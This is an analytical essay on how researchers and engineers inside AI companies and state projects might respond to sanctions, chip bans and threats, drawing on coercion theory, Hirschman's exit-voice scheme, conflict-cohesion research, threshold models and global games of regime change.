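# Defection, sabotage and splits inside AI programmes under outside pressure

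## What counts as coercion, defection, sabotage and a split in an AI programme?

An AI programme is a company, laboratory or state project that develops advanced artificial intelligence, together with its staff, chips, code and models. Governments increasingly treat such programmes as matters of national security and put pressure on them from outside by cutting off chip supplies, blacklisting firms and issuing legal orders. Some strategists have also proposed that states threaten rival projects with sabotage. The basic question is what a programme's researchers and engineers do when it loses its chips or a foreign power threatens it.

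People in an AI programme under outside pressure may carry on as before, or unite and work harder. They may also complain, resign, talk to a journalist, copy files for a foreign government, quietly damage the work, or leave together and start again elsewhere. These outcomes differ greatly in how much they harm the programme and in what the other side gains, but people who speak loosely of "defections" or a "brain drain" fail to distinguish them.

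### Four kinds of pressure

External coercion is pressure by an actor outside the programme, including its own government, that imposes or threatens losses or penalties to change what the programme does or can do. Denial takes away something the programme needs, as US export controls do with advanced AI chips for China. Punishment, such as sanctions or threats of attack, tries to change a choice by inflicting or threatening pain. In December 2021, for example, the US Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company. Legal compulsion comes from the programme's own government. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Biden administration used the 1950 Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results. External sabotage is deliberate damage by an outside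 state or group. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime between AI powers, is based on the threat of such sabotage.

The terms "denial" and "punishment" come from a body of theory that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), a primer for military practitioners, lays out its main distinctions. Coercion covers deterrence, a threat that keeps an adversary from starting something, and compellence, a threat that makes an adversary do something. In both cases the target can still refuse and accept the consequences, unlike with brute force, where the stronger side simply takes or destroys what it wants. A coercive threat of punishment works through the target's fear of being hurt, and a threat of denial works through its expectation of failure.

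By that strict standard, some of the four kinds of pressure are not coercion. Schelling's list of things a country can do forcibly, which Biddle quotes, includes denying access. A chip ban that would stay in place whatever the Chinese company did looks more like brute force than a bargain. So does a covert attack that ruins a training run without any message, though it becomes coercion once the victim understands that more attacks will follow unless it stops its work. The wider definition, with its "does or can do", covers both, because an engineer whose data centre has been shut down faces much the same choice whether or not anyone made a demand.

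Whether the coercer has made a demand still affects what insiders can achieve. If it has, people inside the programme can argue for meeting the demand, and the programme may divide over whether to concede. Without a demand, a faction that favours compromise has no terms it can urge the programme to accept.

The four kinds also overlap. For example, a sanction that freezes a company's bank accounts both hurts its owners and stops it from buying hardware.

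How often coercion works is a separate matter from what it does to loyalty. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape looks back on his study of 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to 1991. He found that coercion most often succeeded through denial, which he defines as thwarting an enemy's military strategy for winning the thing in dispute. Punishment and leadership decapitation, meaning attacks on the leaders themselves, rarely succeeded. Because his definition of denial is so specific, the result applies only loosely to chip controls. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes, in which compellence succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Both findings concern whether the target gave way. A programme could refuse every demand and lose half of its engineers, or yield at once and keep its staff, so a record of concessions could make the less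 loyal programme look like the more loyal one.

### Insiders and what they control

An insider is anyone with authorised access to the programme's people, code, data or machines, including people who are not on its payroll. The harm one insider can do depends on what that person controls.

Founders control a company's direction and sometimes its votes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its voting arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public. Once the offering is complete, its seven co-founders will hold, through their own company, a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, will generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Other employees will receive stock that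 votes only on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this arrangement as letting founders and employees acting together overrule the trust.

Anthropic's founders lose their control of the company if too many of them leave. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days. After that, the founders' share and the employees' special stock disappear without compensation. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. There are seven founders, so five would have to leave. Their departures would matter far more than five resignations in an engineering department because they would change who governs one of the leading AI companies.

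Researchers have much less formal control, but they have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that they cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which training runs will fail and why. Engineers run the machines, maintain the code and can sometimes access the model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the code to run them, make up a working AI model. Contractors label data, guard buildings or maintain hardware. They usually have narrower access and often have a smaller stake in the programme's success.

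Government officials are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. In a state project, they appoint the managers and control the budget. In a private project, they used to be outsiders, but this has begun to change. The Cairo Review describes a US executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary 30-day route for companies to give the federal government access to new models before release. An official who tests an unreleased model has authorised access to it and so counts as an insider, but also works for a government that may be pressing the company.

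### From loyalty to sabotage

The standard account of how people respond when an organisation lets them down is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman considered customers of a firm, members of an association and citizens of a state, all facing a decline in what they receive. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and speak up. He assumed that people generally lose nothing by leaving unless loyalty holds them back, whereas voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. Later researchers added neglect, where people stay but put less effort into their work.

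For an AI programme under pressure the scheme needs finer divisions. It matters what an insider hands over, and to whom.

| Response | What insiders do | Place in Hirschman's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Staying loyal | Keep working, perhaps harder than before | Loyalty |
| Protest | Object by letter, petition or refusal, and stay | Voice |
| Departure | Leave, and hand nothing to a rival or to the coercer | Exit |
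| Leak | Disclose internal information to the press or the public | Voice, aimed at an audience outside |
| Defection | Transfer allegiance, secrets or materials to a rival or to the coercer | Exit from the programme's side, though the person may keep the job |
| Insider sabotage | Deliberately damage the work or slow it down | None; neglect comes closest but lacks the intent |
| Fragmentation | Divide into factions or separate organisations with their own leaders, staff or assets | Exit or voice by a group |

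Two of Hirschman's assumptions fit badly here. He had in mind a decline that management could repair if it listened, but under a foreign export ban, managers cannot buy the extra chips their engineers petition for. When the pressure comes from the programme's own government, staff and managers may share the grievance and take it to the same ministry. Protest can also make things worse. The Cairo Review expects that if employees revolted against defence work, US policymakers would not necessarily wait for the market to resolve the dispute and would seek statutory powers and procurement leverage.

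A researcher who leaves may forfeit unvested shares or lose a visa tied to the job. Some states also impose exit controls, which bar people from leaving the country or require them to get permission first. These barriers reduce departures without removing the reasons for them, so by Hirschman's logic the discontent should surface as voice, neglect or, in the worst case, sabotage.

Some cases are hard to place in the table. The most common is the researcher who takes a job with a competitor and brings tacit knowledge with her. It seems better to call the move a departure if contract and law permit it and she takes no documents, code or trade secrets, and to keep "defection" for cases where she does take them, or where she knowingly goes over to the other side in a conflict between states. People in this industry change employers all the time, so the word would be of little use if it covered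 every such move, as a literal reading would.

A second borderline case involves suppliers. According to public reporting summarised by The Cairo Review, Amazon Web Services alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The US government, which temporarily restricted access to the model, thus received information about a programme it was putting under pressure. Yet few people would call a cloud provider a defector for reporting a security flaw, which suggests that the test for defection has to include intent and a duty of secrecy.

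### Why departures are a poor measure of defection

Departures are the easiest of the seven responses to count, since people announce new jobs and change their profiles online. But the number of departures is a poor guide to how common the other six are, because it can overstate or understate them.

The number of people who leave a programme is a poor measure of defection. Most people who leave hand over nothing, so a wave of resignations may include no defections. The defectors most useful to a rival have a strong reason to stay, because they lose access when they leave. A programme may therefore lose its most valuable code in a year when nobody resigns. Strict exit controls also keep departures low, so a low number under them is little evidence of what staff would do if they were free to go.

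A count of departures can also hide the most important one. Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 people loses 100 in an ordinary year and 150 in a year of sanctions, and one of the 150 takes the model weights to a foreign government. The 50 additional departures are an inconvenience. The defection adds less than one percent to the total but may matter more than all the other departures combined.

### Turnover and splits without coercion

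AI organisations lose people and break apart even when no government is pressing them. The best-known example is Anthropic, which former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction. The break began with a handful of resignations and produced a leading competitor, for which International Business Times reports possible valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Under the table's definitions this was fragmentation, because a group left and built a separate organisation with its own leaders and staff.

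OpenAI came close to a much larger rupture in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By press counts at the time, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. The letter combined voice with a threat of exit, and in Schelling's terms it was compellence by insiders against their own board. Hardly any of the signatories had to leave, so a count of resignations would have shown very little of how close the company came to losing most of its staff.

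Smaller breaks followed. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman, left in May 2024 and launched Safe Superintelligence with two partners the next month. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Within about four years, former senior staff of OpenAI had set up three new AI developers. Nothing in the public record suggests that sanctions, chip controls or foreign threats drove any of them out. Disputes over strategy and control, together with investors willing to fund new companies, seem to have been enough to cause the departures.

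These cases come from the American labour market, where changing jobs is easy and capital is plentiful, so they are not a reliable guide to every programme. A closed state project would presumably lose fewer people in normal times. China's leading developers probably fall between the two. The Cairo Review describes private firms and young researchers there competing intensely with one another, and official Chinese policy encourages movement between companies and research institutes.

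Anyone who claims that coercion drove people out of a programme, or split it, therefore has to show a difference from what would have happened anyway. The natural comparison is with a similar programme that escaped the pressure. Suppose that 10 of every 100 researchers left a laboratory in the year before a chip ban and 14 in the year after. If departures at a comparable laboratory outside the ban rose from 10 to 13 per 100 over the same period, the ban accounts for about one of the four extra departures, and conditions in the wider job market account for the other three.

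The comparison is harder to make for defection and sabotage, because both are rare and stay hidden unless someone looks for them. Security services tend to look harder once a confrontation has begun, so a rise in arrests after a round of sanctions could mean that more insiders changed sides, or only that investigators caught more of those who would have changed sides anyway.

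## Why does pressure from outside unite some groups and break others?

A chip ban or a threat of attack could raise or lower the normal rate of departures from an AI programme. Sociologists and political scientists have studied how outside pressure affects other groups, from nations at war to protest movements under repression, and their research helps explain whether members want to stay together. Economists and some sociologists have built mathematical models of people deciding whether to join a revolt, sell a currency or quit, when the outcome depends on how many others do the same. These models show how private doubts can turn into a mass exit.

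### Two rival predictions

The idea that an enemy unites a group goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote about conflict in the early twentieth century. Simmel argued that conflict can also divide a group, because it presses members so closely together that they must either get along or break with one another. A war may therefore be a divided state's last chance to overcome its quarrels, or may destroy it. Smithey and Kurtz, writing about the repression of dissidents, draw on Simmel's idea that the opposite of conflict is apathy rather than cooperation. People under attack start to care about what their group does, which can make them more loyal or more quarrelsome.

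The American sociologist Lewis Coser turned Simmel's remarks into a set of propositions in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). He expected outside conflict to strengthen a group only if its members already agreed on the basics and saw the danger as a threat to them all. Without that agreement, he expected the group to become apathetic and eventually disintegrate.

Twenty years later, Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed the evidence from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science. He found the hypothesis easy to illustrate but "not uniformly true", because other variables affect whether conflict produces cohesion. Researchers usually attach demanding conditions to the hypothesis. The threat must be real and affect the whole group, and members must believe that a common effort could do something about it. The group also needs some cohesion to begin with,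 and leaders who can enforce unity and reassure people.

A company that loses its chip supply to a ban may meet some of these conditions but not others. The ban threatens everyone's work, which should help unite them. But if the engineers believe they can't replace the missing chips however hard they work, a common effort will look pointless. A domestic chipmaker with a usable substitute would therefore improve morale more than one would expect from the hardware alone, because it would give people something to work towards.

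Unity can also come at the expense of some members. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a later review, reports that conflict between groups shapes emotional bonds, encourages self-sacrifice and promotes stereotypes of insiders and outsiders. In a laboratory that employs researchers from the country applying the pressure, such stereotypes could lead colleagues to suspect those researchers and drive out people who wanted to stay.

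The rival prediction is that pressure widens the gap between hardliners and moderates. Moderates want to settle as the damage grows, while hardliners take it as proof that the other side will never deal fairly. In a blacklisted AI company, one camp might want to drop the company's military contracts to get off the list, while another might want to take state money and develop ways around the ban.

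### The rules a group had before the pressure

McLauchlin and Pearlman (2012), in *Out-Group Conflict, In-Group Unity?*, reject both predictions as general rules. They argue that repression amplifies whatever trend towards cooperation or conflict a movement already had. Every movement has procedures and relationships that settle who decides what, and these favour some members over others. In quiet times, the members who do badly out of this arrangement put up with it. Repression disrupts it, and members have to decide whether it is worth restoring. They cooperate more than before if most of them were satisfied with it, but if many were not, they use the disruption to fight over who is in charge.

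They support the argument by comparing four episodes of sudden repression from the Kurdish movement in Iraq and the Palestinian national movement. The wider history of the two movements includes both kinds of shock. In March 1975 Iran, which had been arming a Kurdish revolt in Iraq, struck a deal with Baghdad and withdrew its support, and the revolt collapsed. Within months, Jalal Talabani and others who had long resented Mustafa Barzani's hold on the movement founded a rival party, the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan. In 1988, while the Iraqi army was destroying Kurdish villages and using poison gas, Talabani's party and the Barzani family's Kurdistan Democratic Party joined several smaller parties in a common front. The two had begun to settle their feud before the worst of the attacks, so the repression strengthened an existing trend.

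During the first Palestinian uprising, which began in 1987, the secular factions ran strikes and boycotts through a joint underground leadership despite mass arrests. After the second uprising began in 2000, Israeli raids wrecked much of the Palestinian Authority. In 2007 the Islamist movement Hamas, which had never accepted the Authority's founding agreements, drove its rival Fatah out of Gaza by force.

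The Kurdish parties fell out again when the pressure eased. After the 1991 Gulf War, Western air patrols kept Iraqi forces out of the Kurdish north. The two main parties nearly tied in the May 1992 election and divided power equally. Within two years they were at war, and the fighting killed about 4,000 people. *Divided We Fall*, a dissertation on Palestinian and Kurdish leaders, explains this pattern with a broader theory that moderately challenging environments lead to unity and exceptionally open ones to fragmentation. By that logic, a programme could hold together through years of sanctions and split after they end.

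McLauchlin and Pearlman's explanation is hard to test on four episodes. An analyst who already knows that a movement split can nearly always find earlier complaints about its leaders, so testing the theory requires a measure of satisfaction taken before the shock. For AI programmes, staff surveys or records of internal disputes might provide one. A chip ban would also strain the programmes' rules directly, because managers with half the compute they expected would have to decide which teams get it. Researchers who trusted the old allocation would probably accept a smaller share, while those who thought it was rigged would have a new reason to leave or challenge the leadership.

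Concessions can also divide a group. In *E pluribus unum, ex uno plures*, Seymour, Bakke and Cunningham (2016) tested explanations for why ethnopolitical movements fragment, using an original dataset and a case study of Punjab in India. Repression and accommodation, in which the state grants some of a movement's demands, were both among the central factors. For a blacklisted company, the equivalent of accommodation would be an offer of licences for weaker chips. A team that could manage with them would want to accept, but one that had staked its work on self-reliance would not.

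The damage a split does depends on how it divides the group. *A Plague of Initials*, an earlier article by the same three researchers (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour, 2012), measures fragmentation by the number of organisations in a movement, how institutionalised they are and how power is distributed among them. By these measures, a laboratory that loses a team of five to a start-up has barely fragmented, while one whose research and engineering divisions each claim the same data centre has fragmented badly, though each split adds one organisation.

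### Pressure on everyone and pressure on a few

Coser's condition that the danger must threaten the whole group has some experimental support. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Psychology of Repression and Polarization*, Nugent (2020) had some participants read or hear about repression aimed at a particular group, and others about repression that affected everyone. Accounts of targeted repression made participants identify more strongly with their own group and increased polarisation between groups, while accounts of widespread repression lowered both. Repression seemed to affect polarisation by changing identity, because people who had suffered separately thought of themselves as a separate group.

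Nugent then compared opposition groups in Egypt and Tunisia. Egypt's rulers had mainly persecuted the Muslim Brotherhood, while Tunisia's had persecuted Islamists and secular opponents alike. After the uprisings of 2011, the Egyptian opposition was bitterly divided, but the Tunisian opposition agreed on a constitution. The two countries differ in many other ways, including the power of their armies, so the comparison mainly makes the experiment's finding more plausible. The experiment's weakness is that a laboratory cue is far milder than prison.

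Governments also use both targeted and widespread pressure on technology companies. A ban on chip sales to a company affects all its engineers. In October 2022, by contrast, the US government barred American citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. In a factory with a mixed staff, that rule forced some people to choose between their job and the law but did not apply to their colleagues. Nugent's result suggests that targeted measures like this are more likely to set colleagues against each other.

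### One engineer's choice

Even within one organisation, members respond to the same pressure in opposite ways. *The Rebel Alliance Strikes Back* examines why some members of the Republic of New Africa, a black-nationalist group in the United States, took part more after repression while others dropped out. The organisation as a whole hit back, but that is little guide to how any given member reacted. The same must be true of a laboratory with a thousand employees whose salaries, families and views of the mission differ.

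A simple inequality captures the main considerations for one of them. An engineer leaves if

O − P > V·s + L − C

On the left, O is the value of her best outside option and P is the penalty for leaving, such as forfeited shares or a travel ban. On the right, V is what the programme's success would be worth to her and s is the probability that it succeeds. L is her attachment to her colleagues and the cause, and C is the harm that the pressure does to those who stay, such as a place on a sanctions list. The table uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact.

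| Situation | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pressure | 60 − 10 = 50 | 100 × 0.6 + 10 − 0 = 70 | Stays |
| Pressure cuts s to 0.4 and raises C to 5 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 100 × 0.4 + 10 − 5 = 45 | Leaves |
| The same, with a rally effect that lifts L to 20 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 100 × 0.4 + 20 − 5 = 55 | Stays |
| The same pressure, no rally, exit controls raise P to 30 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 100 × 0.4 + 10 − 5 = 45 | Stays unwillingly |

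The lower chance of success, s, reduces the engineer's incentive to stay by 20 points, while the higher personal cost of staying, C, reduces it by 5. Denial lowers s and punishment raises C, so in this example a coercer who takes away the chips achieves four times as much as one who makes her life unpleasant. A contractor who cares little whether the programme succeeds would respond differently. With V at 20, the same fall in s reduces his incentive to stay by only 4 points, so he would respond mainly to what the pressure did to his own pay and safety.

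Pressure can also change the terms the example holds constant. If foreign employers refuse to hire from a sanctioned company, O might fall from 60 to 50. Leaving would then be worth 40 and staying 45, so she would stay even without a rally effect. A government that wants to draw engineers away from a rival therefore weakens its own policy if it closes its labour market to them. Threats may also raise V if they persuade staff that their country badly needs the technology.

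According to press reports, China has applied exit controls to some of its AI researchers. An engineer who would rather leave may consider sabotage when such controls stop her. She may still decide against it if she wants the programme to succeed. If she values its success (V) at 100 points, a hidden fault that cut its chances from 0.4 to 0.3 would lose her 10 points, on top of the risk of getting caught. An employee who has come to think the technology dangerous, and whose V is zero or negative, would face no such loss. He would probably have left without the controls, but they keep him in the programme with his access intact.

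The penalty for leaving works only if those who stay escape it. In *Repression as a Double-edged Sword*, Bischof and Fink find that repression in the Arab world stops deterring rebels when rulers use it indiscriminately, because staying peaceful then brings no benefit. Exit controls can fail in the same way. Suppose a security service raises P to 30 by taking away passports and interrogating families, but treats loyal staff just as badly, so C rises from 5 to 25. Staying is now worth 25 and leaving 30, and the engineer looks for a way out again.

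### How one departure becomes many

Several terms in the inequality depend on the engineer's colleagues, although it models her choice as if she made it alone. When good people leave, the programme becomes less likely to succeed, and the remaining staff have more work and fewer friends to stay for. If many leave at once, managers may also be unable to punish them all.

Suppose that s falls by 0.05 for every 10 percent of the staff who leave, which makes staying worth 5 points less to the engineer. Before the pressure, staying was worth 20 points more than leaving, so she would stay until 40 percent of her colleagues had left. Under pressure and with the rally effect, staying is worth only 5 points more, so she would leave once more than 10 percent had gone. She stays in both situations, so a count of departures would show no change, even though it would now take far fewer departures to make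 her leave.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced the idea of this tipping point and gave it its standard name, the threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he would have to see join first. At that point, he begins to gain more than he loses by joining. Radicals have low thresholds and conservatives have high ones. Instigators have a threshold of zero, so they will riot even if nobody else does.

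Granovetter's best-known example, applied here to people deciding whether to leave a laboratory, shows how little the average attitude may matter. Suppose each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must leave before they will, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 leaves, then the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have gone. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the first person would leave and the other 99 would stay.

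A survey of the two laboratories would find almost identical morale, but an outsider who saw only the results would call one staff disloyal and the other loyal. Managers would gain more by persuading whoever would leave second to wait than by raising everyone's morale a little. But they rarely know who that person is, and she may not know it herself until someone else leaves.

Such models became popular as explanations of the Arab uprisings of 2011, and *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) criticises them. One obvious weakness is that they can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because whether or not a crowd formed, one can say that the thresholds lined up or that there was a gap. The models also assume that each person has a fixed threshold and acts on it, but employees under a hostile government or nervous managers have good reason to hide what they think.

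Granovetter's simple example also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. In a real programme, people know what their own team is doing and hear rumours about the rest. *When does repression work?* presents a model in which the structure of the social network largely determines whether repression reduces participation or provokes an angry backlash. A resignation by someone with friends in every department can therefore matter more than one by a more senior researcher who works alone.

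### The breaking point of a programme

After a sudden blacklisting, hundreds of people may have to decide in the same week whether to leave, each guessing what the others will do, without time to watch colleagues go one by one. Economists analyse such situations with global games, which are models where each player has a slightly different private estimate of the true situation. They first used these models to study problems such as runs on currencies and banks.

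*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) uses a simple game in which many small players decide whether to attack a regime. Its payoffs are easy to apply to an AI programme. Suppose θ is the share of staff the programme can lose and still survive. An insider who leaves loses c. If the programme collapses, she also gains 1, because she found a new job before everyone else started looking, so her payoff is 1 − c. If it survives, her payoff is −c. Staying is worth 0 in either case.

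If everyone knew θ exactly, the model could not predict what would happen. In a programme that can survive the loss of 30 percent of its staff, for example, each insider does best to stay if she expects the others to stay and to leave if she expects a mass exit, so either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. Private estimates of θ remove this ambiguity. Suppose each insider's estimate is off by at most σ in either direction, with all errors in this range equally likely, and she leaves if her estimate is below some cutoff x*. Two conditions then determine the breaking point θ*, the strength below which the programme collapses.

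First, an insider whose estimate is exactly x* must be indifferent, so the probability that she assigns to a collapse must equal the cost of leaving:

(θ* − x* + σ) / 2σ = c

Second, at the breaking point the share of staff that leaves must equal the share that the programme can lose:

(x* − θ* + σ) / 2σ = θ*

When the two equations are added, x* and σ cancel, which gives c + θ* = 1, or

θ* = 1 − c

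The result is exact if staff have no prior view of the programme's strength. If they share a prior view, the result holds in the limit as their private estimates become very precise.

When the cost of leaving, c, is 0.8, only programmes that cannot survive losing 20 percent of their staff break. When c falls to 0.6, that threshold rises to 40 percent. The programme in the earlier example can lose 30 percent, so if insiders' estimates are accurate to within 5 percentage points, they lie between 0.25 and 0.35. Insiders leave if their estimate is below the cutoff x*. When c is 0.8, x* is 0.17 and nobody leaves. When c is 0.6, x* is 0.39 and everybody leaves, although the programme is just as strong. A foreign government could lower c this much by offering visas and jobs, without interfering with the programme's chips, and exit controls would raise c.

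Ordinary turnover makes the programme more fragile in this model. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) adds a group of partisans who attack the regime whatever they believe about its strength. In an AI programme, the nearest equivalent is staff who would leave anyway. The paper's two equilibrium conditions give a breaking point of α + (1 − α)(1 − c), where α is the partisans' share. If 10 percent of the staff would leave anyway and the cost c is 0.8, the breaking point is 0.28 rather than 0.2. Those departures reduce the further losses the programme can absorb, and the other staff know it. A laboratory in a fluid labour market could therefore break under pressure that a closed state institute of the same strength would survive.

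*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models players who can attack a regime repeatedly and learn over time. The regime's underlying strength may predict whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks. Phases in which no attack is possible can alternate with phases in which a large one can occur, even if the regime's strength never changes. A quiet first year under export controls is therefore weak evidence that an AI programme's staff will stay.

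### Public letters, official messages and secrecy

A public letter can solve the problem that stopped Granovetter's second group after one departure. The highest threshold in that group is 99, so every member would be willing to leave if all the others did. They stay only because nobody will go second. A letter that says "we will leave unless the directors resign" lets people commit on condition that enough others join, and they give up much less by signing than by resigning. As the list grows, each signatory sees how many colleagues feel the same way and knows that the others see it too. The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 had this form, and probably few of its signatories would have resigned alone on the first morning.

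In a global game, a widely read letter has a less predictable effect. The game has a single breaking point only if people rely mostly on private information. Once everyone has read the same letter and knows that everyone else has, people can come to expect either that most will leave or that most will stay, and either expectation is again self-fulfilling. A letter with few signatures may also reassure the rest, because it shows that most colleagues are not ready to leave.

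Managers and governments also send signals when they tighten the rules. In the version of the game where leaders choose how hard it is to attack, Lukyanov finds that only those of middling strength find it worthwhile to make attacking harder, because the weakest have nothing worth defending and the strongest do not need the protection. A leader who intervenes therefore shows that the regime is not about to collapse, and in this equilibrium the attack stops altogether. But he also shows that he is not entirely secure, and Lukyanov warns that a very harsh measure can come across as a "signal of fear" and invite more aggression. How employees interpret a laboratory's decision to collect passports will depend on what they believed beforehand, and those who had assumed that all was well will see it as a bad sign.

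The quality of their information matters too. Lukyanov compares equilibria with harsher and milder interventions, and finds that harsher interventions leave leaders worse off when private estimates are precise. When the estimates are vague, harsher interventions still hurt the leaders who have to use them, but they benefit somewhat stronger leaders who don't intervene, because fewer people attack those leaders.

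Lukyanov and Makhmudova model a regime and an opposition leader who can both use resources to influence what citizens believe, and assume that citizens believe what they hear. At the point of collapse, the regime puts nothing into propaganda because survival is worth nothing to it. The opposition still gains from a collapse, so it keeps trying to persuade citizens. It puts in more effort when citizens' private information is precise, and less when attacking would do them more harm. Applied to an AI programme, this suggests that recruiters and hostile governments would concentrate on laboratories that already look unstable. Because it assumes citizens believe what they hear, the model probably exaggerates the effect on researchers, who can check many claims about their own laboratory.

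In models where people respond to colleagues they see leaving, a programme can stop a cascade by hiding departures. In models where people respond to their own estimates of the programme's strength, secrecy only makes those estimates vary more. It does not move the breaking point, because σ drops out of the formula. For example, suppose the programme that can lose 30 percent of its staff has a leaving cost of 0.8, and estimates are off by up to 30 points instead of 5. About 3 percent of the staff now leave because they are badly misinformed, although the programme was never in danger.

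Both models describe actions that become safer or more worthwhile when others join in, such as departures, protest and fragmentation. Defection and sabotage are usually solitary. An engineer who sells model weights gains nothing if others do the same, and a wave of resignations may hurt him if it leads managers to review everyone's access. Secrecy that keeps colleagues from organising also makes it harder for them to notice what he is doing.

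### From movements to employers

Most of the evidence on cohesion comes from movements that faced prison or death, and an AI company is a different kind of group. *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (Zeineddine, 2025) adopts a definition from earlier work in which repression aims to prevent, control or constrain protest. A chip ban aims to limit what a company can build and may leave its staff personally unharmed. Members of a movement also cannot pursue their cause elsewhere, whereas a machine-learning researcher can often soon do similar work for a competitor. These differences should make departures more common in companies than in movements, and violent splits much rarer.

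Companies can also keep people in ways that movements cannot. In the engineer example, a retention bonus worth 10 points would matter as much as the whole rally effect. A faction that leaves a company cannot lawfully take the servers or the code, so dissidents need an investor before they can found a rival, and sanctions may scare investors away. A company that can replace a third of its engineers within a few months can also survive a much larger exodus, which gives it a higher θ in the global game. But replacing them depends on people still applying, and the pressure that makes current staff think about leaving is also likely to put off recruits.

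## Did sanctions, bombing and battle break the loyalty of elites and soldiers?

Business owners under sanctions and factory workers under bombardment have wages, property and careers to think about, so they are a better guide to how an AI company's staff might behave than activists who risk prison. Open betrayal was rare among them, and most kept quiet, worked less or left if they could. Soldiers have less in common with salaried staff, but historians can often find out how many deserted or changed sides, and in some armies the numbers were large.

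### Hardship and political collapse

In November 1965 the white-minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain, and Britain and then the United Nations imposed sanctions. *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, sets out a general theory with examples from this case. Galtung described what he called the naive theory of economic warfare, in which more hardship causes more political disintegration. Under this theory, a government imposing sanctions need only increase the hardship until the target's people turn on their leaders.

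Galtung thought the theory overlooked how people adapt to hardship by giving up some goods, making others at home and smuggling the rest. Hardship may also unite them at first, and disintegration may come much later or never. He expected unity when people saw the sanctions as an attack on all of them, felt no sympathy for the attacker and saw no better alternative to their own side's goals. Most white Rhodesians fitted this description. Their government held out until 1979, when guerrilla war and diplomatic pressure, as well as sanctions, led it to negotiate.

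Galtung saw something similar in Serbia in 1993, during the Yugoslav wars. *Economic sanctions* (Galtung, 2006), an edited version of his notes from that time, reports that the democratic opposition disagreed with Slobodan Milošević's government, above all over violence, but agreed with it that the sanctions were unjust. His evidence was conversation and observation, so it can't show how common this view was. But it does show that people can share their leaders' resentment of outside pressure without trusting those leaders any more than before. An AI engineer might likewise think a chip ban is unfair and still want a different boss.

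### Sanctions and leaders' hold on office

In *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, Marinov (2005) followed a large panel of countries over time and found that economic pressure made leaders more likely to lose office. If sanctions usually united people behind their rulers, sanctioned rulers should last longer instead. Marinov argues that sanctions can't succeed without destabilizing leaders, because a leader has little reason to give in unless holding out endangers his position.

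Licht (2015) suspected that such estimates were too high, because leaders who attract sanctions may differ from other leaders in how likely they are to lose power even without sanctions. She allowed for this difference in her model, used better data on how leaders lost power, and found a much smaller effect. She concluded that sanctions "rarely destabilize their targets".

The effect of sanctions seems to depend on the type of regime more than the average suggests. *Dealing with Tyranny* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2010) studied authoritarian regimes from 1960 to 1997 using survival models, which estimate a ruler's chance of losing power over time, and corrected for the fact that sanctions are not imposed at random. Sanctions made personalist dictators, who rule through personal control rather than through a party or an army, more likely to lose power, both by regular succession and by irregular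 means such as a coup. They had little effect on whether leaders of single-party and military regimes stayed in power.

Their explanation is that personalist rulers depend heavily on foreign revenue to pay their supporters, and sanctions cut it off. A ruling party can raise taxes at home and spend the money on its supporters and police. Since a coup needs insiders, this result comes closer than the others to measuring disloyalty within a regime.

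China is a single-party state, so the study gives little reason to expect chip controls to turn its officials against their leaders. A private AI company may be more like a personalist regime if its founder keeps staff with bonuses and shares that depend on foreign investors. A state institute with a guaranteed budget would have less trouble paying people to stay.

### Public opinion in Russia

Russia has good opinion polls for an authoritarian country under sanctions, so researchers could test the rally effect directly. Frye (2019), in *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, reports two survey experiments there. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally Around the Flag?*, in the first Frye surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people in November 2016. He randomly gave respondents different versions of the questions, some of which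 mentioned US sanctions or the annexation of Crimea that prompted them.

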